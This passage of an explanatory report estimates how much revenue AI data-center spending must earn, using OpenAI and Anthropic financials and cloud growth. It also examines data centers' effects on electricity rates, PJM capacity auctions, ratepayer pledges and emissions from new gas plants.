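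Ted Pick, the chief executive of Morgan Stanley, a bank that earns fees when companies raise money, put AI capital expenditure at about $1 trillion, probably counting many more companies than the largest four. He said this spending was already adding 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points to American economic output. But building a data center adds to measured output even if the data center never earns back its cost.

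## How much revenue the spending needs, and how much there is

A data center that adds to output pays off for investors only if its sales cover its running costs, the money spent on building and equipping it, and a return for the people who financed it. These requirements give a yearly revenue target, which can be compared with what AI companies take in.

### What $1 trillion has to earn in a year

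Part of the target is depreciation, which comes to $120 billion a year for $600 billion of chips that last five years. The rest is the cost of capital, the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require. If half the money comes from loans at 6% and half from shareholders who want 14%, the cost of capital is 10%.

A level yearly charge that covers both works like a mortgage payment. For an investment C that lasts T years at a required return r, it is

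yearly charge = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−T)

The formula makes T equal yearly payments worth C today, after discounting each one at rate r for the years until it arrives. For a $1,000 chip that lasts two years, with a 10% return, the yearly charge is about $576. In the first year, $100 of that is the return and $476 pays back part of the chip's cost. In the second year, $52 is the return on the remaining $524, and the rest of the charge pays back that $524.

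Suppose companies spend $1 trillion, of which $600 billion goes to chips that last five years and $400 billion to buildings and power equipment that last 20. Suppose also that they need a 10% return and keep 60 cents of every dollar of revenue after electricity, salaries and other running costs. To recover the spending and earn that return, they would need $158 billion a year for the chips and $47 billion for the rest, or about $205 billion after running costs. That would take about $342 billion of revenue a year.

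The operating margin is the share of revenue left after running costs and depreciation. Here it would be about 19%, because $342 billion of revenue minus $137 billion of running costs and $140 billion of depreciation leaves $65 billion.

The table changes one assumption at a time. One row gives hardware a larger share of the cost, because *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts chips and other hardware at around 80% of the cost of a data center.

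| Changed assumption | Yearly charge | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $205 billion | $342 billion |
| Chips last 6 years | $185 billion | $308 billion |
| Chips last 3 years | $288 billion | $480 billion |
| Hardware is 80% of the cost | $235 billion | $391 billion |
| Required return is 5% | $171 billion | $284 billion |
| Required return is 15% | $243 billion | $405 billion |
| 40% of revenue is left after running costs | $205 billion | $513 billion |

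In their accounts, companies assume chip lifetimes near the favorable end of this range. Microsoft adopted a six-year lifetime for its servers in 2022, and Alphabet did the same in 2023. Meta expected to cut its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion by changing its accounting estimate to five and a half years. Nobody yet knows how long the chips bought in 2025 and 2026 will earn more than they cost to run.

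The formula also assumes that a chip earns the same amount every year. If its earnings fell by 30% a year instead, the chips would have to bring in $268 billion after running costs in their first year, and the revenue needed that year would be about $525 billion. A year's wait for data centers to open, at 10%, raises the amount that sales have to recover to $1.1 trillion, which takes about $376 billion of revenue a year.

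The 60% is probably the least certain input, because a customer's money passes through several companies before any of it pays for a chip. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion of its $17 billion in third-quarter revenue on computing, or about 58 cents per dollar. If the owners of those computers spent a quarter of that on electricity and staff, about 44 cents of each customer dollar would be left for chips and buildings. The $1 trillion of spending would then need about $470 billion of revenue a year.

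### When the spending repeats every year

Companies plan to keep spending after the first $1 trillion. If they only replaced worn-out chips, buying another $600 billion worth every five years, the revenue needed would stay at $342 billion a year. If they spent a new $1 trillion every year, each year's data centers would add to the revenue needed for the earlier ones, bringing the total to $684 billion in the second year and about $1.7 trillion in the fifth. After that it would rise more slowly, because companies would retire the oldest chips as they added new ones.

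Depreciation builds up in the same way. A company spending a steady $1 trillion a year would report $140 billion of depreciation in the first year and $700 billion in the fifth. Profits can therefore look healthy early in a building boom, while cash flow is already negative.

The four largest spenders plan to spend about $735 billion in 2026. Under the original assumptions, that would require about $250 billion of yearly revenue, and five years of spending at that rate would require nearly $1.3 trillion. Both revenue figures are too high for AI alone because some of the spending is not for AI, but they also leave out other companies' spending.

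### What OpenAI and Anthropic take in

OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI, so their accounts are the best place to look for AI revenue. Recognized revenue is money a company has earned by delivering a service. An annualized run rate is revenue from a recent period, often a month, scaled up to a full year.

The difference is large when sales are growing quickly. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times what it was a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Four such quarters would total $40 billion. September's revenue multiplied by 12 was almost $50 billion, KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* reports. But OpenAI expects only $35 billion for all of 2026, because its sales were much lower early in the year.

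In September, news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, attributes the $20 billion difference to accounting. When a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's models through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, and the $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate its revenue using Anthropic's method. Both methods follow American accounting rules. The full $100 is the better figure for judging whether customers pay enough to support the data centers, as long as the cloud company's cut isn't counted again.

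Anthropic's revenue figures come from its filing to go public, which it submitted in October and updated with third-quarter results on November 2. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue as $16.96 billion, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier. The quarterly accounts are unaudited.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
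| Growth from the second quarter | nearly 50% | 47% |
| Operating loss, including stock-based pay | about $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Cash | expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 | $3.45 billion of free cash flow in the first half |

Together OpenAI and Anthropic took in $27 billion, a yearly pace of $108 billion. Counting OpenAI's revenue the way Anthropic counts its own might raise that to about $124 billion. This is roughly half of what the four spenders' 2026 plans would need, and about a third of the $342 billion that $1 trillion of spending would need.

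Many of the data centers in those plans have not opened yet, so a fairer comparison is with revenue in 2027 or 2028. OpenAI has told investors to expect about $105 billion in 2027. If Anthropic merely doubled its third-quarter pace, the two would take in about $240 billion, close to the $250 billion. But by then the companies will have spent hundreds of billions more, and OpenAI would have to triple its revenue in a year to meet its forecast.

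Most of this money seems to come from outside demand, not just from suppliers financing their customers. More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the past year, up from 950 a year earlier. Customers from a year ago now spend about nine times as much. But growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and price cuts and contractual discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

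### Profits, losses and cash

Anthropic comes much closer than OpenAI to covering its costs. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. It attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing that it rented at short notice and to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Excluding the donations and stock-based pay, its operating margin fell from 19% to 15%. Stock-based pay still matters to investors because it dilutes their shares, but the adjusted margin suggests that Anthropic's customers roughly cover the computing it uses today.

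Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, including about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud. Spread evenly over two decades, the total would be about $45 billion a year, only a little above what Anthropic now spends on computing, but the payments will probably be larger in the earlier years. Tully counted $630 billion of such deals in the October filing and found that Anthropic could not cancel about 70% of them by value, so it would owe that money even if its sales fell.

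The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a third-quarter operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). The Financial Times reported a loss of about $13.5 billion. The higher figure includes stock-based pay, which probably explains the difference. Both figures exceed OpenAI's revenue for the quarter.

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027. Adding revenue to cash burn puts total spending at roughly $80 billion in 2026 and $145 billion in 2027. OpenAI thus expects its revenue to triple but its need for outside money to hardly fall, because it expects spending to grow by about 80%. In July it forecast negative free cash flow of $278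 billion from 2026 to 2030, so it has yet to receive most of the money it needs.

That money may be expensive. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies and has given investors more time to join a $20 billion funding round. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), or more than $100 billion, according to Dina. With either amount, Anthropic can afford several years of losses much larger than its present ones.

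Net profit or loss is a poor measure of how these companies' businesses are doing, because changes in the value of investments and financing can outweigh the results of the business itself. Anthropic's net loss for the third quarter was $23.3 billion, mostly because its convertible notes, a kind of debt that can turn into shares, had risen in value. *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (TechSpot, 2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion, and *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) puts its spending at $34 billion. The difference is the $21 billion loss in TechSpot's headline. Zitron reports a loss of about $38.5 billion, which must also include items outside that spending.

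### Adding the cloud companies without counting twice

Microsoft, Google and Amazon also earn money from AI, but their cloud revenue includes databases, storage and ordinary servers, as well as payments from the AI developers. Suppose a customer buys $100 of AI through a cloud company, which keeps $20 and passes $80 to the developer. The developer then pays the same cloud company $50 for computing. Under Anthropic's accounting method, the developer records $100 and the cloud company $70, for a total of $170, although the customer paid only $100.

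Growth in cloud revenue gives a rough upper estimate of the revenue that the developers' accounts miss. Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, brought in $33.2 billion in the September quarter, up 48% (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). That is about $11 billion more than a year earlier. Google's cloud revenue slightly more than doubled from $15.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025, an increase of about $16 billion. AWS's revenue grew by about $13 billion.

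The three clouds gained about $39 billion in quarterly revenue. If all of it came from AI, and none of it from OpenAI or Anthropic, AI revenue would be $66 billion a quarter, or about $265 billion a year. This surely overstates the new sales, because much of Anthropic's computing bill probably goes to these three companies. But it leaves out the AI that the clouds already sold in 2025 and subscriptions such as Microsoft's AI assistant for office workers.

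Meta's revenue from AI is even harder to measure. The company earns nearly all of its revenue from advertising, and better AI can raise that revenue by choosing ads people are more likely to click on. Advertisers don't pay separately for the AI, so even an accurate count of AI sales would leave out this gain. The same is true of Google's advertising. The gain could be many billions of dollars a year, but separating it from ordinary growth would require knowing what the ads would have earned without the new models.

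A reasonable range for AI sales in the autumn of 2026 is about $108 billion to $265 billion a year, not counting gains in advertising. Sales would have to grow by roughly 37% to 63% a year for five years to reach the $1.3 trillion that five years of spending at the 2026 rate would require. They are currently growing far faster than that, but few businesses of this size have sustained such rates for five years.

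Microsoft offers a cleaner test because it is a single company. Its quarterly capital expenditure is $45.2 billion, three-quarters of it on short-lived assets. If those assets last five years and the rest last 20, Microsoft needs about $17 billion of revenue a year to earn a 10% return on one quarter's spending, assuming 60% of revenue is left after running costs. A year of spending at that rate would need about $68 billion of revenue a year. Azure's annualized revenue grew by about $43 billion over the past 12 months, supported by lower spending. If it grew by 48% again, it would add about $64 billion, nearly the amount needed.

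This test is somewhat harsh, because some of the equipment replaces old servers or supports Microsoft's other products. But some of Azure's growth comes from AI developers that might not be able to keep paying. Microsoft forecast Azure growth of up to 50% for the current quarter, according to 格隆汇.

Microsoft can also wait longer than most for its spending to pay off. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* reports operating income of $45.9 billion on revenue of $92.3 billion, a margin of 50%. Customers have signed contracts for another $677 billion of its services, up 73% in a year. New commercial orders in the quarter, however, were 12% below an unusually high figure a year earlier. The Irish Times' *Microsoft’s cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* (2026) described a widening financial divide among the biggest spenders, and free cash flow is already negative at Amazon, Alphabet and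 Meta.

### Why published estimates disagree

Published estimates of the revenue that AI needs differ by more than a factor of three. In June 2024 David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, estimated $600 billion a year. He started with Nvidia's yearly chip sales of $150 billion, doubled that to cover the rest of the data center, and doubled it again because the companies renting the chips need to make a margin. In September 2025 the consulting firm Bain estimated that the industry would need $2 trillion of yearly revenue by 2030 and would fall $800 billion short. Two months later, analysts at the bank JPMorgan estimated that a 10% return on AI investment through 2030 would require $650 billion of revenue a year.

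Some of the gap comes from different expectations of how much companies would build. Most of the rest comes from different assumptions about the share of revenue that can go to capital spending. Cahn assumes that half of revenue can pay for data centers, so spending $1 trillion a year would require $2 trillion in yearly revenue. Bain started from $500 billion of yearly investment and assumed that cloud companies can sustainably spend about a quarter of their revenue on it. At that share, spending $1 trillion a year would require about $4 trillion in yearly revenue.

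The formula above gives about $1.7 trillion by the fifth year of such spending, which is closer to Cahn's result. Bain's rule makes sense for a company that also employs many engineers and salespeople, but it may be too strict for AI, where computing is a much larger share of the cost. The one-year revenue target of $342 billion is for a single round of investment, while Bain's $2 trillion is for investment that continues. This difference explains more of the apparent disagreement than any view about the technology does.

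Investors in the AI developers need a different estimate, because they have to earn back the price of their shares rather than the cost of the chips. PitchBook (2026) calculated that revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with a gross margin of 40% to 50%, would justify Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. PitchBook put Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44% but found that a margin below 35% would cut the company's fair value by 70% to 81%.

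Anthropic would have to grow by 52% to 63% a year from its third-quarter pace to reach that revenue. The shares now value the company at about $1.4 trillion, so the revenue it needs has probably risen. If that revenue rose in proportion to the valuation, Anthropic would need $500 billion to $650 billion, more than the whole industry earns from AI today. PitchBook still thought the optimists had the better case on the quality of Anthropic's revenue and the direction of its margins, while the pessimists had the better case on how much capital the business uses.

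### Figures that would settle it

The rental price of older chips will be one of the earliest signs of whether the spending will pay off, because it shows how long a chip keeps bringing in revenue. If chips bought in 2024 still rent for well above their running costs in 2029, the five-year life in the example will have been about right. The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic paid significantly more for short-term computing in the third quarter than under its long contracts, which suggests that computing was scarce. But around the start of December, The Information reported unsold servers and falling rental rates for Nvidia's chips. The shortage may have eased during the autumn, or the two pieces of evidence may concern different chips.

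For the developers, the number to follow is revenue per dollar spent on computing. Anthropic took in less than 70 cents per dollar in the last quarter of 2025, $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 and about $1.70 in the third. If the ratio recovers as cheaper long-term computing replaces short-term computing, Anthropic's explanation for its loss will have been right. A further fall would suggest that price cuts are causing the loss. Revenue near $105 billion in 2027 would support OpenAI's plan if the company burned no more than $40 billion in cash, but not if it spent much more to reach that revenue.

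Free cash flow is easier to misread, because it would improve within months if Amazon or Alphabet stopped building, even if the existing data centers never earned back their cost. A better sign would be cash flow turning positive while spending and cloud revenue continued to grow. Depreciation rises automatically as a result of past spending, so the rise doesn't by itself prove that the spending has failed. It becomes a warning when it grows faster than cloud revenue for several quarters, or when a company writes off chips before the end of their assumed life.

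## What data centers do to electricity bills and emissions

AI companies could earn enough to repay their investors and still leave other people with higher electricity bills and more pollution, the other two worries Haystack's respondents raised. Both problems arise because data centers use so much electricity.

### How much electricity data centers use

Data centers worldwide used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that studies energy markets. A TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours, roughly what 95,000 American homes use in a year. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centers will use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity demand.

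Much of that growth will be in the United States. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projects that American data centers will use about 240 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024, a 130% increase. This implies a rise from about 185 TWh to about 425 TWh, or from about 4% of the country's electricity to about 9%.

The speed of the increase matters more for prices than the share does. American electricity demand had barely grown for years, so utilities had little reason to build. In 2025 demand grew by 2%, more than three times the average rate of the previous decade, and data centers contributed about half of the increase, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that American demand will grow by more than 420 TWh over the next five years.

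Other forecasts show how uncertain these numbers are. In December 2024, the federal Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers had used 176 TWh in 2023 and would use between 325 and 580 TWh in 2028. The top of that range is more than a third above the IEA's figure for 2030. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) estimates that servers used 7% of commercial electricity in 2025, or roughly 105 TWh. That excludes cooling, but cooling probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the EIA's estimate and the IEA's. The EIA projects that servers will use between 446 and 818 TWh in 2050.

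The agency's first surveys of the industry may provide better measurements. In March, the EIA (2026) started three voluntary pilot studies and identified 196 companies with data centers in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. The EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts that electricity generation nationwide will grow by 2.7% in 2026 and 1.2% in 2027. A hot summer was one reason for the larger increase in 2026.

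Forecasting is hard partly because AI is becoming more efficient while people use it for heavier work. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA. Replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 TWh a year. But generating a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple query, so a shift to heavier tasks can easily cancel a tenfold gain in efficiency.

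The forecasts also assume that companies keep building data centers, and the IEA warns that this will depend on what investors expect to earn. If the people who told Haystack that AI investments may not pay off are right, data centers will probably use less electricity than forecast.

### How utilities turn costs into rates

In much of the country, a state commission sets the rates that a utility may charge. It adds up the utility's yearly costs, including fuel, wages, depreciation on power plants and lines, and a return for investors. The average rate is then

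average rate = yearly costs / electricity sold

A utility with costs of $10 billion and sales of 100 TWh has to charge an average of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh). If new data centers buy another 20 TWh and serving them adds $1 billion of costs, the average rate falls to 9.2 cents ($11 billion over 120 TWh). If serving them adds $3 billion, the rate rises to 10.8 cents. The rate stays the same if the added costs are $2 billion, which is what 20 TWh would bring in at the old rate. A household that uses 10,000 kWh a year would save $83 a year in the first case and pay $83 more in the second.

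Data centers are likely to lower other customers' bills when a utility has plants and lines that it rarely uses fully, because customers already pay for that equipment and a new customer can share the cost. Bills are likely to rise when the utility has to build more.

Other customers' rates can also change differently from the average. In the $1 billion case, data centers that negotiated a rate of 4 cents would pay $0.8 billion. Everyone else would cover the remaining $10.2 billion, so their rate would rise to 10.2 cents even though the average had fallen. In the $3 billion case, charging the data centers 15 cents would cover all the added cost and leave everyone else at 10 cents.

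In *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, Burgess (2026) accuses some utilities of calculating rates from updated costs but older, lower sales. In the $1 billion case, dividing $11 billion by the old 100 TWh would give a rate of 11 cents per kilowatt-hour. The utility would then collect $13.2 billion by selling 120 TWh, which is $2.2 billion more than its costs. Some states make utilities return such a surplus, while others let them keep it until the commission next reviews their rates.

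### Why one price can make everyone pay more

Large parts of the country also have a wholesale electricity market, through which the cost of serving data centers can reach households without any decision by a state commission. PJM Interconnection operates the largest of these markets and runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. In addition to what power plants earn from selling electricity, PJM pays them to be available when demand is highest. It buys this availability, called capacity, in auctions held before the year it is needed.

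PJM accepts offers from power plants, starting with the cheapest, until it has enough supply. Every plant it accepts receives the same price, which is normally set by the most expensive offer accepted. Because supply can't grow quickly, a small increase in demand can raise the price a lot.

For example, customers might need 100,000 megawatts (MW) of capacity at a price of $100 per MW per day, which costs them $3.65 billion a year. Data centers then add 5,000 MW of demand, which raises the price to $150. The data centers pay the full market price for their own capacity, about $270 million a year, but the other customers now pay $5.48 billion for the same 100,000 MW, an increase of $1.8 billion a year. Most of the extra money goes to plants that were already running.

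PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the results of recent auctions. Each delivery year starts in June.

| Delivery year | Price per MW per day | Capacity bought, at that price |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion |

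Capacity for a household that draws 3 kilowatts at the time of peak demand costs about $32 a year at the 2024/25 price and $356 at the latest one, a difference of $27 a month. Many households will see a smaller increase because their utility owns power plants or bought capacity under an earlier contract. Capacity is only one part of a bill, and its effect varies by state and utility, according to Southern Maryland News Net's *Data Center Power Demand Expected to Add Billions in Costs Across Maryland* (2026).

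The increase looks larger measured from 2024/25 than from an earlier year such as 2018/19, when the price was about $165. Starting with the 2025/26 auction, PJM also changed how much capacity it credits to each plant, which reduced the supply it counted. But a price cap held down prices in the last three auctions. PJM estimates that without the cap, the price in the July 2026 auction would have been about $555, and $777 in the Chicago area. The total would have been $29.7 billion.

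Customers are paying high prices that are supposed to attract new power plants but so far have attracted few. New and expanded plants supplied only 525 MW in the July auction, and PJM still fell 6,831 MW short of its reliability target. The auction took place about 23 months before the delivery year instead of the usual three years or more, which left little time to build. The price cap can also discourage investment. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) adds that investors don't know how fast data centers will grow or what PJM's future rules will be.

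### How much of the increase comes from data centers

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, attributes $6.3 billion of the July auction's $16.4 billion total to data centers. Its president, Joseph Bowring, told the trade publication Utility Dive that data centers account for $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the combined total for the last four auctions. That is about $110 a year over four years for each of the roughly 67 million people in PJM's region, although businesses will pay part of it.

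The monitor's estimates compare the actual results with what the auctions would have produced without data centers. This is a reasonable way to isolate their effect, but it can't fully capture how power companies would have reacted to lower prices. More old plants might have closed, which would have raised prices again. The estimates also leave out the higher energy and transmission costs that Bowring says data centers have caused.

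Customers are paying for data centers that are still unfinished. These accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion in data center costs in the December 2025 auction, Utility Dive reported. PJM (2025) had raised its peak demand forecast for that auction by about 5,250 MW, and data centers accounted for nearly 5,100 MW of the increase.

If developers cancel those projects, customers will have paid for capacity they didn't need. Developers often ask several utilities for power before choosing a site, which can make one project look like several. PJM's executives warned that such requests had inflated its demand forecast, and PJM has since cut it, according to Energy Connects' *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom*. PJM still expects peak demand to rise by 17% by 2030.

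### Why studies disagree about rates

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle compared states between 2019 and 2024 and found that inflation-adjusted electricity rates generally fell where demand grew fastest and rose where it shrank. This fits the case in which 20 TWh of new demand adds only $1 billion of costs. But states where it was cheap to add power may also have attracted more data centers, so demand growth may not have caused all of the difference. The study period also ended before PJM's higher capacity prices reached customers in June 2025.

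Virginia has more data centers than any other state. In a December 2024 study, its legislature's audit commission concluded that data centers were then paying the full cost of their service, but that their continued growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation. The increase would come from building new plants and power lines, which cost more than the old ones.

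Other studies look at particular costs. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found in 2025 that utilities in seven PJM states had passed more than $4 billion of the cost of connecting data centers to the grid on to all their customers. A study like this can find a real cost to households even where average rates fall, because it doesn't count the revenue from data centers.

Forecasts are mostly more pessimistic than studies of the past. The consulting firm ICF estimated that growing electricity demand could raise monthly bills by 15% to 40% by 2030, according to Boak (2026), in *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*. That would add $22 to $60 to a $150 bill. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and North Carolina State universities estimated that data centers and cryptocurrency mining would raise bills by about 8% nationally by 2030, but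 by more than 25% in parts of Virginia.

The IEA attributes the disagreement to how much spare supply each region has. Where supply is plentiful, a steady new customer lowers prices by spreading fixed costs over more electricity. Data centers can be steady customers because they can run day and night, but they are also large and concentrated in a few areas, and developers can build them faster than utilities can build power plants. The past studies and the pessimistic forecasts could both be right if the spare supply is running out, as PJM's shortages suggest.

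Data centers are only one of several reasons that bills are rising. Utilities also cite higher fuel prices and the cost of protecting the grid from extreme weather, according to an EIA outlook that Facilities Dive (2026) quotes. In California, wildfires have been a major cause. A household can't tell from its bill how much of an increase comes from AI, so public anger at data centers, including the November votes against them, is weak evidence about their effect on bills.

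### Special rates for large customers

States are trying to protect other customers with large-load tariffs, which are separate rates and contract terms for very big users. These tariffs usually require a data center to commit for many years and to pay a minimum amount whether or not it uses the power. In 2025, Ohio's regulators approved a tariff for the utility AEP Ohio. It requires new data centers to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve. A data center that reserved 100 MW and used only 40 MW would still pay for 85 MW.

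The rule also reduced speculative requests. Requests to AEP Ohio for data center power fell from about 30,000 MW to about 13,000 MW once developers had to make a commitment. Similar rules elsewhere could make PJM's forecasts more accurate and save customers from paying for capacity that nobody will use.

An Oklahoma bill covers new facilities that add at least 75 MW of demand, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *House Advances Rep. Boles' Bill to Protect Ratepayers* (2026). In May, Florida Governor Ron DeSantis signed a law that he said would stop utilities from passing data centers' energy costs to households and small businesses. New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year ban on building large data centers.

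Congress has been more cautious. In September, the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would require state regulators only to consider a standard under which data centers of 100 MW or more pay for the upgrades they need. "This bill does not impose a federal mandate," its sponsor, Gabe Evans, said in Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands*. Howland (2026) reported in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* that analysts thought the bill would largely reinforce what states were already doing and that the Senate was unlikely to pass it before the midterm elections.

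Large-load tariffs work best for costs that a utility can trace to one customer, such as a substation. They do much less to limit regional capacity prices, so a data center in Ohio can pay its full tariff and still raise the price for a household in New Jersey.

### The technology companies' pledge

On March 4, 2026, seven companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. According to the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), they guaranteed that their data centers would not raise household electricity costs. They agreed to:

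- build, bring or buy the new power supply that their data centers need;
- pay for all the new lines and other delivery equipment that serve them;
- negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay them whether or not they use the power;
- invest in local communities and work with grid operators to make the grid more reliable.

The pledge is a voluntary commitment by the industry, as Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* (2026) explains. The proclamation sets no penalty for breaking the pledge and no method for checking whether household costs have gone up. President Trump described the pledge as "PR help".

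In July, the White House announced that nearly 200 more utilities, developers, governors and others had joined the pledge, which it said would now cover 80% of the power delivered to American homes and businesses. Adding utilities could matter because they can propose electricity rates, which the original seven companies could not set. Boak reported that it was still unclear whether consumers would see real savings.

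Bowring argues that the companies can't keep the promise under PJM's current rules. Even a company that pays for its own lines and capacity raises the single price that everyone pays, unless it also adds enough new supply to match its demand. The July auction, four months after the signing, again ended at the price cap, which shows that companies paying their own bills isn't enough to protect other customers. It doesn't prove that the companies broke their promise, since nobody could have built a power plant in four months.

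Bowring proposes that data centers arrange their own power supply. For those that can't, PJM would hold separate auctions for 15-year contracts. Other customers would no longer pay for uncertain forecasts of data center demand. The plan's weakness is that new plants may take years to come online, so some data centers would have to wait or shut down during shortages.

PJM has chosen a narrower version, a one-time purchase to fill the shortage from the July auction. *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (Howland, 2026) reports that, because of concerns about who would pay, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate power markets, approved only part of the plan in September. *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) describes a new version that would start on March 1, 2027. PJM would sign contracts of up to 15 years at an average price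 of no more than $555 per MW per day, and would divide the cost among areas according to how much their large customers' demand had grown.

At the maximum price, 6,800 MW would cost about $1.4 billion a year, or $21 billion over 15 years. But utilities have lowered their forecasts for large customers, and analysts at the bank Jefferies think PJM might need as little as 630 MW, according to *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). That would cost about $130 million a year. Such a large revision within a few months supports Bowring's complaint that households have been paying for guesses. PJM's plan also charges the companies that supply electricity in each area, so households are protected only if those companies pass the cost to the data centers rather than to all their customers.

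### From electricity to emissions

A data center's emissions from electricity are the energy it uses multiplied by the carbon dioxide (CO₂) released per unit. A data center that draws one gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours (MWh). At 0.4 tonnes of CO₂ per MWh, a little above the American average, that causes about 3.5 million tonnes of emissions. At the same rate, the 425 TWh (425 million MWh) that the IEA expects American data centers to use in 2030 would cause 170 million tonnes, or about 3.5% of the country's current CO₂ emissions from energy.

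A data center's emissions depend heavily on its source of power. The two gas figures in the table below are BloombergNEF estimates reported by Heatmap, converted from pounds. The table leaves out methane that leaks from wells and pipelines, which would raise the gas figures.

| Power source | Tonnes of CO₂ per MWh | Emissions from 1 GW running all year |
|---|---|---|
| Wind, solar or nuclear | almost none | almost none |
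| Combined-cycle gas | 0.37 | 3.2 million tonnes |
| Simple-cycle gas | 0.63 | 5.5 million tonnes |
| Coal | about 1.0 | about 9 million tonnes |

A grid's average emissions rate can understate the emissions a new data center adds. Wind, solar and nuclear plants usually already produce as much as they can, so when demand rises, the grid operator often has to turn up a gas or coal plant. EIA's *Fossil generation could rise with faster-than-expected growth in data center power demand* (2026) examines this risk. Over several years, though, revenue from new demand can also fund new wind and solar farms, so the long-run effect depends on what companies build.

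Data centers might also keep old coal plants open by raising the plants' earnings. PJM's July auction provides only limited evidence for this. Owners offered about 3,500 MW less coal capacity than in the previous auction, mainly because they planned to close some plants. Even more plants might have closed without high capacity prices.

### New gas plants

The most direct increase in emissions comes from gas plants that companies build for their own data centers. For the Socrates project in Ohio, for example, the gas pipeline company Williams planned to spend $1.6 billion on 400 MW of gas power for Meta. Morgan Stanley analysts later said the project had grown to $2 billion and 750 MW.

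Socrates uses small simple-cycle turbines of about 14 to 23 MW each. A simple-cycle plant burns gas to turn a turbine and releases the hot exhaust. A combined-cycle plant also uses the exhaust to make steam that turns a second turbine, so it gets more electricity from the same gas. A simple-cycle plant emits about 70% more CO₂ per MWh than a combined-cycle plant.

Companies accept the lower efficiency because they can get the power sooner, and a data center full of idle chips loses far more money than a more efficient plant would save on fuel. According to Morgan Stanley, Williams can set up this kind of plant in 18 months, while one joint venture's combined-cycle plants might not be finished until 2032.

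Some of the 750 MW at Socrates would be spare capacity. The IEA calculates that a site with its own gas plant needs 30% to 70% more capacity than its data center uses. On that basis, 750 MW could supply a steady demand of about 440 to 580 MW and would emit 2.4 to 3.2 million tonnes of CO₂ a year, about as much as 530,000 to 690,000 typical American cars.

On-site gas could supply data centers with 15 to 27 GW by 2030, mostly in the United States, but developers have started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the American projects. At 60% of capacity and average emissions of 0.5 tonnes per MWh, those plants would emit 39 to 71 million tonnes a year.

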